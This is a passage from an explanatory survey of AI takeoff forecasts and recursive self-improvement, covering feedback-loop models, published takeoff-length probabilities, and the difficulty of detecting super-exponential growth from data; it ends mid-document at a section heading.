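| Doublings of software | Time on fixed chips | Time with improving chips |
|---|---|---|
| First ten | 65 months | 44 months |
| Next ten | 130 months | 25 months |

With improving chips, software doublings take slightly longer at first, going from about 4.6 months to 4.7. They begin to shorten only after about a year and a half, and the twentieth takes 1.6 months. Someone measuring software progress during the first year would see it slowing and might conclude that the feedback was too weak, although the wider loop was already strong enough. The example leaves out the time needed to get new chips into use, which would delay the turning point.

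Money also links software to hardware. More capable AI earns more income, which companies can spend on chips and data to make AI still more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could accelerate even without better algorithms. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for much of their spending, so for now the loop depends heavily on what investors expect AI to earn later.

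Hardware loops also face obstacles outside the laboratory. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If such cancellations cause a shortage of computing power, they can delay a takeoff even if the software is ready.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) illustrates this with a scenario in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI. If twice the computing power needed for human-level AI is available when the software first reaches that level, supply must still grow 50-fold. This takes almost 16 years at the scenario's growth rate of about 28% a year, but a little over three years at 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips.

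Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three ways in which the loops might combine:

- In a *gradual* scenario, software and chip technology aren't enough to produce acceleration. Progress continues at about the pace of 2020–2024 until chip production joins the loop, then speeds up until effective computing power doubles within months or less.
- In a *bumpy* scenario, software improves rapidly about a thousandfold and then slows. A second acceleration begins later, through hardware.
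- In a *rapid* scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and production so much that the hardware loops take over before progress visibly slows.

The physical limits are high enough that even the gradual scenario could end with extremely fast progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest that effective computing power might eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as today. Part of their evidence is that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so this is weak evidence about how quickly factories could produce general-purpose chips.

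### Several organisations as one loop

A feedback loop can also span several companies. One company may publish a method that another uses to build a better research tool, which the first company then buys. Burtsev shows that sharing improvements this way can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even if no organisation could achieve this alone.

Burtsev's measure is a reproduction number, R, like the one used for the spread of a disease. It compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder further progress becomes. In the standard research equation, R equals r. For an isolated organisation, the effects of an improvement grow with each round of development if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

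Suppose three companies each have an R of 0.7. If they don't affect one another, an improvement worth 1 unit to a company leads to a further 0.7 in the next round, then 0.49, and less than 0.03 after ten rounds. Now suppose each company also gains 0.2 from every unit of improvement at each of the other two. If all three start with an improvement worth 1, each gets 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 in the next round, then 1.21, and about 2.6 after ten rounds. The network's R is 1.1, although each company's own R is still 0.7.

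Burtsev simulates a similar case with three organisations that share a great deal, and human-level AI becomes superintelligent in about 2.8 years. In another simulation the organisations share little, and the transition takes 6.1 years, even though they put in more research effort and complete each round of development sooner. Burtsev chose the strength of every connection for illustration, so these durations aren't forecasts. No one has measured how much one AI company's improvements speed up research at another.

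If sharing is strong, studies of a single company could miss much of the feedback. Sharing also eases one of the main worries about takeoff and adds to another. As Hanson argued, sharing makes it harder for one project to pull far ahead, but in Burtsev's model it makes the whole field more likely to accelerate.

A network only just above the threshold would still accelerate slowly. In Burtsev's model, the effects of an improvement can't grow more than R-fold in the time one round takes, however much research the organisations do. With six-month rounds, those effects would need at least 3.6 years to double if R is 1.1, but could double in about four months if R is 3. If research becomes hard enough to push R below 1, a major discovery could raise it again and start a new acceleration.

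## Published forecasts of how long the transition takes

Most of the detailed forecasts of takeoff length come from Davidson and his co-authors or from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. The forecasts cover different stretches of the transition. One starts when AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, and another starts when AI can do all the coding at an AI company.

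### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy forecasts the time from AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. It counts AI as able to do a task only if adapting AI to the task would be profitable and would take no more than a year for an organisation that made it a priority. In the model, capability depends on the effective computing power used in training. AI speeds up research on software and chips, and spending rises as the value of AI becomes obvious.

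The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective computing power the second milestone requires than the first, and on how fast developers can supply it. Davidson's best guess was that the second requires 10,000 times as much. He expected effective computing power to be growing more than fivefold a year by then, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at a hundredfold. A three-year takeoff requires growth of about 22-fold a year.

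There is little evidence about the gap in training compute between AI that can do 20% of human tasks and AI that can do all of them. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes about ten times the computing power. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of human tasks, the gap might be only tenfold. But machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700 without coming close to doing everything. AI could likewise reach 20% long before it could do the rest, because it never gets tired and remembers so much.

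Davidson gave three sets of probabilities, all assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. The first two columns use his central estimate that training such an AI would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. The last column uses a lower figure of 10³¹ operations.

| Takeoff shorter than | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, lower training requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | none given | none given |
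| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

With the lower requirement, developers reach both milestones while they can still expand their training runs quickly, for example by buying a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson said his probabilities were still changing and the three-month figure was especially unreliable. He also thought that, because so much AI labour would be available for research, going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

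Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his model originally put human-level AI in 2040, but with updated inputs it gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth also shortens the time needed to cross any given gap, so his 2023 probabilities probably understate how fast a transition his model would now predict.

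### Years of progress in one year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden start where the 2023 forecast ended, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research. They estimate how much progress better software alone would then bring, measured in years of AI progress at recent rates, which include gains from both software and computing power. They give about a 60% chance that software would deliver more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would deliver more than ten. Any growth in computing power would add to this progress.

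The model has four main inputs: how much automation speeds up software progress at the start, the returns to research (r), how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when more researchers work in parallel. These inputs don't describe what the resulting AI could do, so Davidson and Houlden use an estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold gain in software might make possible. A company might go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking 120 times as fast. Each would be about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above a median one.

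### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed fast forecast, is a month-by-month story of how AI might go from helping programmers to superintelligence. In the story, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The team later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

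A separate calculation supported the one-year takeoff. For each step between two milestones, the forecasters estimated how long people would need to do all the research themselves. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the step, and filled in the values between. As an invented example, suppose a step would take people four years, and AI makes research five times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast at the end. If the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each unit of work done, the step takes a little under five months. Both kinds of estimate are guesses about research and AI systems that don't yet exist.

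*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was improving at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, on measures that could be quantified. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about a year and a half instead of one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would lengthen the takeoff further.

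By then the group had replaced the old calculation with the AI Futures Model, which uses these milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI that makes all the company's human researchers obsolete.
- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial Superintelligence:** AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

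This superintelligence is far weaker than Bostrom's, which has to outstrip all of humanity combined.

In the model, once AI does the coding, further progress depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Experiments need scarce computing power, so an AI that picks better ones gets more from the same chips. Whether taste alone can sustain an accelerating feedback loop depends on how quickly AI's taste improves, how much that improvement speeds up research, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

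With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own forecasts are 30% and 60%. Lifland's three-year figure is higher because it allows for AI that helps design and make chips and speeds up the rest of the economy, which the model leaves out. This adjustment moves the median from more than three years to less than three.

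The earlier calculation predicted a faster takeoff. In its central case, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so five doublings took 2.8 times as long as the first one. In the new model's central case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if better research taste is the only source of progress, so five doublings take 7.4 times as long as the first. Growth in computing power and better coding shorten that time. The AI Futures Project still gave a 38% chance to a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

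### The 2026 updates

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the time needed to train each new system, which the model had omitted. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. They also clarified that their forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Brendan Halstead also adjusted the length of takeoff by hand, using his own judgement. To allow for faster chip production, he gave each simulation a maximum time from Automated Coder to expert-dominating AI, drawn with equal chances from two years, five years, ten years and no maximum. To allow for unknown delays, he gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months. The maximum guarantees at least a 25% chance of a takeoff within two years, 50% within five and 75% within ten, whatever the rest of the model produces.

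In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and their probabilities of expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

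These are arrival dates. The update also gives one from a simple model of Davidson's, which puts superintelligence about a year after the update, provided that improvements in software alone can sustain an explosion. But the group's dates also limit how long one step can take. No Superhuman AI Researcher existed when the update appeared on 10 November 2026, so if one comes first and expert-dominating AI follows before 2028, the step between them must take less than 14 months. The forecasters therefore give at least a 35–65% chance to a step that short.

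Others drew weaker conclusions from METR's evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate, because the report barely tests whether a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. He thinks an explosion "could still go either way".

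Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, which the AI Futures Model treats as more AI research. Sceptics think this step will need data from other fields that AI can't collect by doing AI research, and a report about speed at one AI company can't show that they are wrong. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments has contributed about as much to Anthropic's acceleration as AI's labour has.

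In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong writer ronbodkin (2026) shows how much depends on this disagreement by adapting the AI Futures Model to split research taste into two parts. The first is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale, which AI can practise because the answer soon comes back. The second is judging whether the thing measured is worth having, which is much harder to check. In the AI Futures Model, taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both parts improve that fast, the adapted model gives expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If the second part improves by only half a standard deviation over the same amount of progress, the date moves to February 2029.

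### What AI researchers report

Surveys of AI researchers don't settle how long the transition will take. A 2023 survey of academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, asked when AI would reach human level. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The 69-year gap doesn't measure the length of takeoff, because both definitions describe the start of Bostrom's transition. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. The AI Futures Project sees nothing close to an expert consensus and suspects that most experts haven't thought much about the question.

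In more recent surveys, researchers estimate how much AI already speeds up their own work, which bears on how fast an explosion would start. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this roughly consistent with METR's estimate. Better algorithms are only one source of AI progress, so to double overall progress, researchers would have to find them about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, which by now might raise the required speedup to about ten times.

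Tadepalli doubts that even a sevenfold speed-up is real, because he calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. That figure matches a rule in which making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times the staff. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Under the same rule, that trade implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compares new AI with older AI, while the Anthropic polls may have measured something closer to the total benefit of AI, so the difference in questions could explain part of the gap between 1.3 and 12.

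### Ceilings and starting speeds

Several of these forecasts use equations that can reach infinity in a finite time, so they need a limit or a stopping point. In Davidson and Houlden's model, growth accelerates towards infinity when r is above 1, until software approaches its limits. In the central case behind *AI 2027*, the speed-up would become infinite after about 3.3 times as long as its first doubling takes, but the forecast stops at superintelligence. The AI Futures Model levels off at the assumed limits of intelligence. In 38% of its simulations, better research taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last.

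Davidson's 2023 forecast largely avoids the problem because it ends when AI can do every cognitive task. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, also largely avoids it. In Kwa's model, AI never does quite all the research, and the tasks left to people limit the pace. Software improves very quickly, but slower than exponentially.

The effect of a ceiling depends on what the forecast measures. The AI Futures Project reports that the limits of intelligence usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence, because its simulations tend to reach superintelligence well below those limits. Davidson and Houlden measure years of progress, so a higher ceiling can directly increase their estimate.

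A worked example separates the effects of the ceiling and the starting speed. Kwa assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so a year of recent progress is a 13-fold gain in the two combined. The example uses the singular loop from Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, in which each doubling of software takes 76.3% as long as the last. The loop runs for one year or until it hits a ceiling. The table shows how many years of progress come from software alone.

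| Length of the first doubling | Ceiling at a thousandfold | Ceiling at a millionfold | Ceiling at a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 months | 2.7 | 5.4 | 10.8 |

The ceiling makes no difference in the top row, because the loop never gets near it. In the bottom row, the ceiling alone determines the year's total, so a faster start would add nothing. The change occurs when the first doubling takes about 2.8 months, which puts the asymptote exactly at the end of the year.

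If software progress has no ceiling, this loop produces three years of progress within a year when the first doubling takes less than 2.99 months, and ten years of progress when it takes less than 2.84 months. These thresholds are so close that almost any first doubling short enough to produce three years of progress would also produce ten. Davidson and Houlden give those outcomes probabilities of 60% and 20%, so most of the difference must come from simulations where software reaches its limits or where the loop accelerates weakly, if at all.

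The estimate of the limits came from interviews in which one author asked people how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. He then had others review the results. Replying to comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in the simulations, and that widening the range would make very dramatic explosions more probable. In the example above, ten years of progress requires a gain of more than a hundred-billionfold, while three years requires only about 2,200-fold. A higher limit would therefore raise the 20% probability of ten years' progress much more than the 60% probability of three years' progress.

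### Precision and guesswork

One objection to all these models is that they turn guesses into percentages. METR's note gives the example of the AI Futures Model, which had 33 parameters. One of them governs whether each doubling in the length of task AI can handle comes more easily than the last, and changing it could move the arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought task length was too poorly defined to determine that parameter's value.

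Kwa's replacement has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It forecasts 99% automation of AI research in 2032, and Kwa concluded that the larger model's conclusions were fairly robust to simplification. This gives some support to the larger model's dates but not to its takeoff lengths, because Kwa left out superhuman research taste, which drives takeoff in the AI Futures Model, and said that his model was only about arrival dates.

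The forecasters mostly agree that their numbers are uncertain. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It defends the model by arguing that people who forecast by intuition make the same guesses without writing them down, whereas anyone can change a number in the model and see how the forecast changes. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and has said that working out how to model takeoff matters more at this stage than finding better values for the inputs. Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

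When the AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 model of arrival dates, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. One of the old model's faults was a simple bug. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the August update, Kokotajlo took comfort from three methods that gave nearly the same date, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views.

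These revisions show how far the published numbers can move within a year. A gap of a few percentage points between two forecasts, such as the model's 26% and Lifland's 30%, is too small to mean much. The revisions do not test any forecast of takeoff length, because no such test is possible until the starting milestone has passed.

### The forecasts side by side

Some of the milestones in these forecasts roughly match. The superhuman coder in the *AI 2027* calculation is only slightly stronger than an Automated Coder, so takeoffs measured from either are nearly comparable. Davidson's AI that can do all AI research is close to a Superhuman AI Researcher. His AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional is somewhat weaker than one that matches top experts. An Automated Coder probably arrives partway through his takeoff, since coding is a large part of AI research but not all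 of it.

The other forecasts contain no equivalent of Davidson and Houlden's result. Three years of progress might or might not be enough to get from automated research to superintelligence, depending on how far apart they are. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) calls both "AGI" (human-level AI) and "superintelligence" slippery terms, and suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, such as batteries and robotics, AI could deliver in a single year. None of the forecasts below uses that measure.

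| Forecast | Start | End | Chance of under 1 year | Chance of under 3 years | Can it be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023, whole economy | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% | 25% | 50% | Only in part: it ends about where Bostrom's takeoff begins |
| Davidson, 2023, AI research | AI could do 20% of AI research | AI could do 100% | 10% | 30% | Only in part: it ends near Superhuman AI Researcher |
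| Davidson, 2023, later step | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Above 50% | None given | Roughly, with the later part of the AI Futures takeoff |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | More than 3 years of progress | About 60% | None given | No: the end is an amount of progress, not an ability |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI does all coding | Superintelligence | About a year in the story | None given | Yes, with the two rows below |
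| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 26% | 43% | Yes |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Expert-dominating AI | At least 35–65% for under 14 months | None given | Only in part: it starts later and ends earlier than the rows above |
| Kwa, 2026 | None | None | None given | None given | No: it forecasts arrival dates |

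## Whether the shape of growth can be read from data

Growth that speeds up every month doesn't have to end in a singularity. Ord gives an example in which some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the curve is e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after one year and three trillion times after two, but it never becomes infinite. Anyone who assumes the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^p, however, has to conclude from the same three months that growth becomes infinite in finite time.

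Small measurement errors can hide the difference. Suppose the three readings were 12%, 17% and 30%. They would then lie on a power-law curve with p = 3.5, which becomes infinite about 40 days after the third reading. Between the first and third readings, A rises by 44% on that curve and by 49% on Ord's.

Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle the question, because whether A blows up depends on how it grows all the way from today's level to infinity. Suppose A doubles every year until it has risen a thousandfold, and then follows a power law with p = 2, starting at the same growth rate. For ten years every measurement gives p = 1, and the singularity comes less than 18 months later. Conversely, growth that has followed a singular curve for nine doublings can stop accelerating at the tenth.

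Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he still treats a measured p above 1 as some evidence of an explosion. He also suggests watching how p changes over time and how far developers can shorten the generation time. These measurements are more useful for short forecasts. In the example that doubles every year, forecasts based on them are right for ten years before they fail.

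### Chess ratings and failure rates

The shape of a curve also depends on what it measures. Elo chess ratings measure strength on a logarithmic scale, usually set so that each additional 120 points roughly doubles a player's odds of beating a given opponent. If a program gains 120 points a year on an opponent that never improves, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds of winning, ignoring draws, grow exponentially.

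| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 360 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,200 | about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program, but its rating rises in a straight line (p = 0), its odds of winning grow exponentially (p = 1), and its share of games won levels off. Ord notes that papers often cite chess as a field where AI has improved only linearly, though they could equally have called the improvement exponential.

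A singularity is harder to create or remove by changing the measure. If the odds became infinite on some date, the rating would become infinite on the same date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But the share of games won can't exceed 100%, so it would reach 100% on that date.

The time between failures can show a singularity even when a system improves at a steady rate. Suppose a system fails at 10% of its tasks, and its developers cut this by one percentage point every month. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over ten months. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 at the start to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This second curve fits the growth equation exactly, with p = 2.

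Ord compares this to a problem in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the singularity at the centre. Ord suggests that a singularity in effective computing power could similarly come from the choice of measure, because even an unlimited amount might leave an AI system poor at work that can't be checked automatically.

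### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of general AI progress, has the same weakness. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of task AI can manage now doubles about every four months, down from every seven.

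Growth has sped up, but the fall in doubling time from seven months to four could be a single step from one exponential to a faster one, or part of a continuing acceleration. Suppose the horizon's next doubling takes four months. If the doubling time then stays the same, the next four doublings take 16 months in total. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take just under 14 months. The forecasts differ by only about two months at that point, but the accelerating one reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months.

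The choice of models matters too. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Taken alone, these figures imply that the horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, which is a slowdown. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, but they show how easily a different choice of models can reverse the apparent direction. The test was also nearing its limit. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the longest horizon it could measure without new tasks.

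A time horizon behaves much like a time between failures. If an AI system is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a 12-hour horizon means a failure rate of about 5.6% an hour. Cutting that rate by half a percentage point each month would make the horizon infinite in less than a year. The system would then be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in METR's test. Ord points out that it might still lack creativity, need far more examples than a person does, or be unable to keep learning on the job.

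He also doubts that longer horizons by themselves would make generation times shrink rapidly, because a horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how fast the AI does it. An AI that can do a month of human work without a mistake might finish it in an hour or in six weeks.

### How soon an ideal observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculated how much evidence an observer would need under very favourable conditions. In their model, software improves in separate steps that arrive at random times. The observer has to decide whether the steps keep arriving at the same average rate, which gives exponential growth, or whether each step raises the arrival rate by a fixed percentage, which leads to a singularity. The observer must be wrong no more than 5% of the time in either case.

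The strength of the acceleration depends on ε = λ − β, which is 0.39 with Chan and colleagues' values. If each improvement raises A by 10%, it also raises the arrival rate by a factor of 1.1^0.39, or about 3.8%. The observer then needs at least 30 improvements. For small improvements, Li and colleagues also give an approximate formula:

number needed ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is 1.645 for a 5% error level, and ℓ is ε × ln(1.1), or 0.037. The formula gives about 29, one fewer than the exact minimum.

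So many are needed because chance affects each waiting time far more than acceleration does. If the initial pace is equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, the first improvement takes 19 days on average. Ten improvements take an average of 6.2 months if growth is steady and 5.3 months if it is accelerating, but chance typically shifts the steady total by about two months, more than the 0.9-month gap. Thirty improvements take an average of 18.6 months if growth is steady and 11.4 months if it is accelerating. That gap is 7.2 months, while chance typically shifts the steady total by only 3.4 months.

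By the thirtieth improvement on the accelerating path, A has risen 17-fold and progress is three times as fast as at the start. The next table shows how the result changes with the size of the improvements.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Total rise in A by then | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 times | 10.1 months |
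| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 17 times | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 512 times | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000 times | about 8 days |

Many small improvements give much earlier warning than a few large ones. Nobody has measured which pattern is closer to AI research, and it isn't obvious what should count as one improvement.

A real observer would also lack most of what this one knows:

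- the pace of progress at the start;
- exactly how strong the acceleration would be, if there is any;
- the date of every improvement, when outsiders see only papers, product releases and partial records of experiments;
- that any acceleration began when the record began;
- that all improvements are the same size and arrive in the random pattern the model assumes.

The ideal observer also decides only once, after a preset number of improvements. Someone who repeated the test after every improvement would have more chances to raise a false alarm.

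If the starting pace is unknown, Li and colleagues suggest but have not proved that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 10% case that is about 45, reached when only about three months remain on average. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect from that many.

Detecting acceleration wouldn't be enough to predict the date of the singularity either. If each improvement doubles A, the average time left until the singularity is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the middle 90% of outcomes run from 2.1 to 7.1 times. These multiples stay the same however close the singularity is. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes a year to prepare would have to begin while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months.

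All this assumes r is known. Li and colleagues also try a spread of values for r that matches the estimate for computer vision. When r is above 1, the median wait for the singularity is 17 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 give arbitrarily long waits.

The test is also limited because it compares singular growth only with exponential growth and leaves out the cases between them. An observer who correctly rejected exponential growth still couldn't tell whether a singularity lay ahead, since a fixed delay before deployment would prevent the singularity but leave growth super-exponential.

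### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Announcements that AI has begun to improve itself don't show the shape of growth, because people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe three uses. Some people mean any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement, some mean feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, and some mean AI doing all the work of improving AI by itself. Anthropic uses the term in the last sense, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Ord uses it whether AI does a small part of the research or all of it, even if the gains soon run out.

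*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects related terms from Good's paper onwards. Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishes a "maximalist" version, where AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, where AI companies become more productive at a compounding rate. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already distinguished singular from other explosive growth in 2019. In their "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, and in "Type II", output becomes infinite in finite time. William Nordhaus instead defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. Anyone could check that definition against national accounts, but it doesn't specify the shape of the growth curve.

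Recursive self-improvement is already under way by the loosest definition. Under Anthropic's definition, people inside a company could recognise it when it happened, but it could happen at any value of r. If r were below 1, progress could slow even with AI designing all of its successors.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for years of progress compressed into months or less, so a takeoff could be an intelligence explosion by one definition but not the other.

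### Breaking the loop into elasticities

In the growth equation, p is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to A, meaning the percentage by which the speed rises when A rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues break the current value of p into parts that researchers might measure separately, and they don't assume that p is constant.

Better software changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it also makes AI more capable, which helps with the research. The total effect is the sum over all such paths, and the strength of a path with several steps is the product of their elasticities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.6. If 1% better software makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up research by 0.6%, the path through AI adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The total is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows. If 1% more capable AI instead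 speeds up research by 0.9%, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates.

For measurement, the condition becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, r, at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort here includes computing power as well as staff. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They based this figure on the relationship between training compute and scores on the index.

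They have almost no evidence for the remaining term, so they solve for the value it has to exceed, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This gives their threshold of 15% more research productivity per point, which means that each doubling of software efficiency has to double research effort as well.

Their estimate of the actual figure, 9%, comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half.

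Changing one assumption at a time can move the result to either side of the threshold:

- If people's work accounts for only a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in that work raises total effort 1.6-fold, and the figure falls to about 3% a point.
- If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, the figure for those eight is 19%, which is above the threshold.
- If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the threshold itself drops to about 7%, and 9% is enough.

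The note for METR calls the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". It says that the most uncertain link is how AI capability affects the pace of algorithmic research, and that an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible.

Even if a measurement put the loop above the threshold, the acceleration might be limited to the abilities that help AI find better algorithms, because the loop needs only those. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that these abilities would accelerate while abilities with wider economic value, which may depend on scarce data, did not. A company would then record faster and faster gains in efficiency, while progress in messier kinds of work could stay slow.

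### What they ask companies to publish

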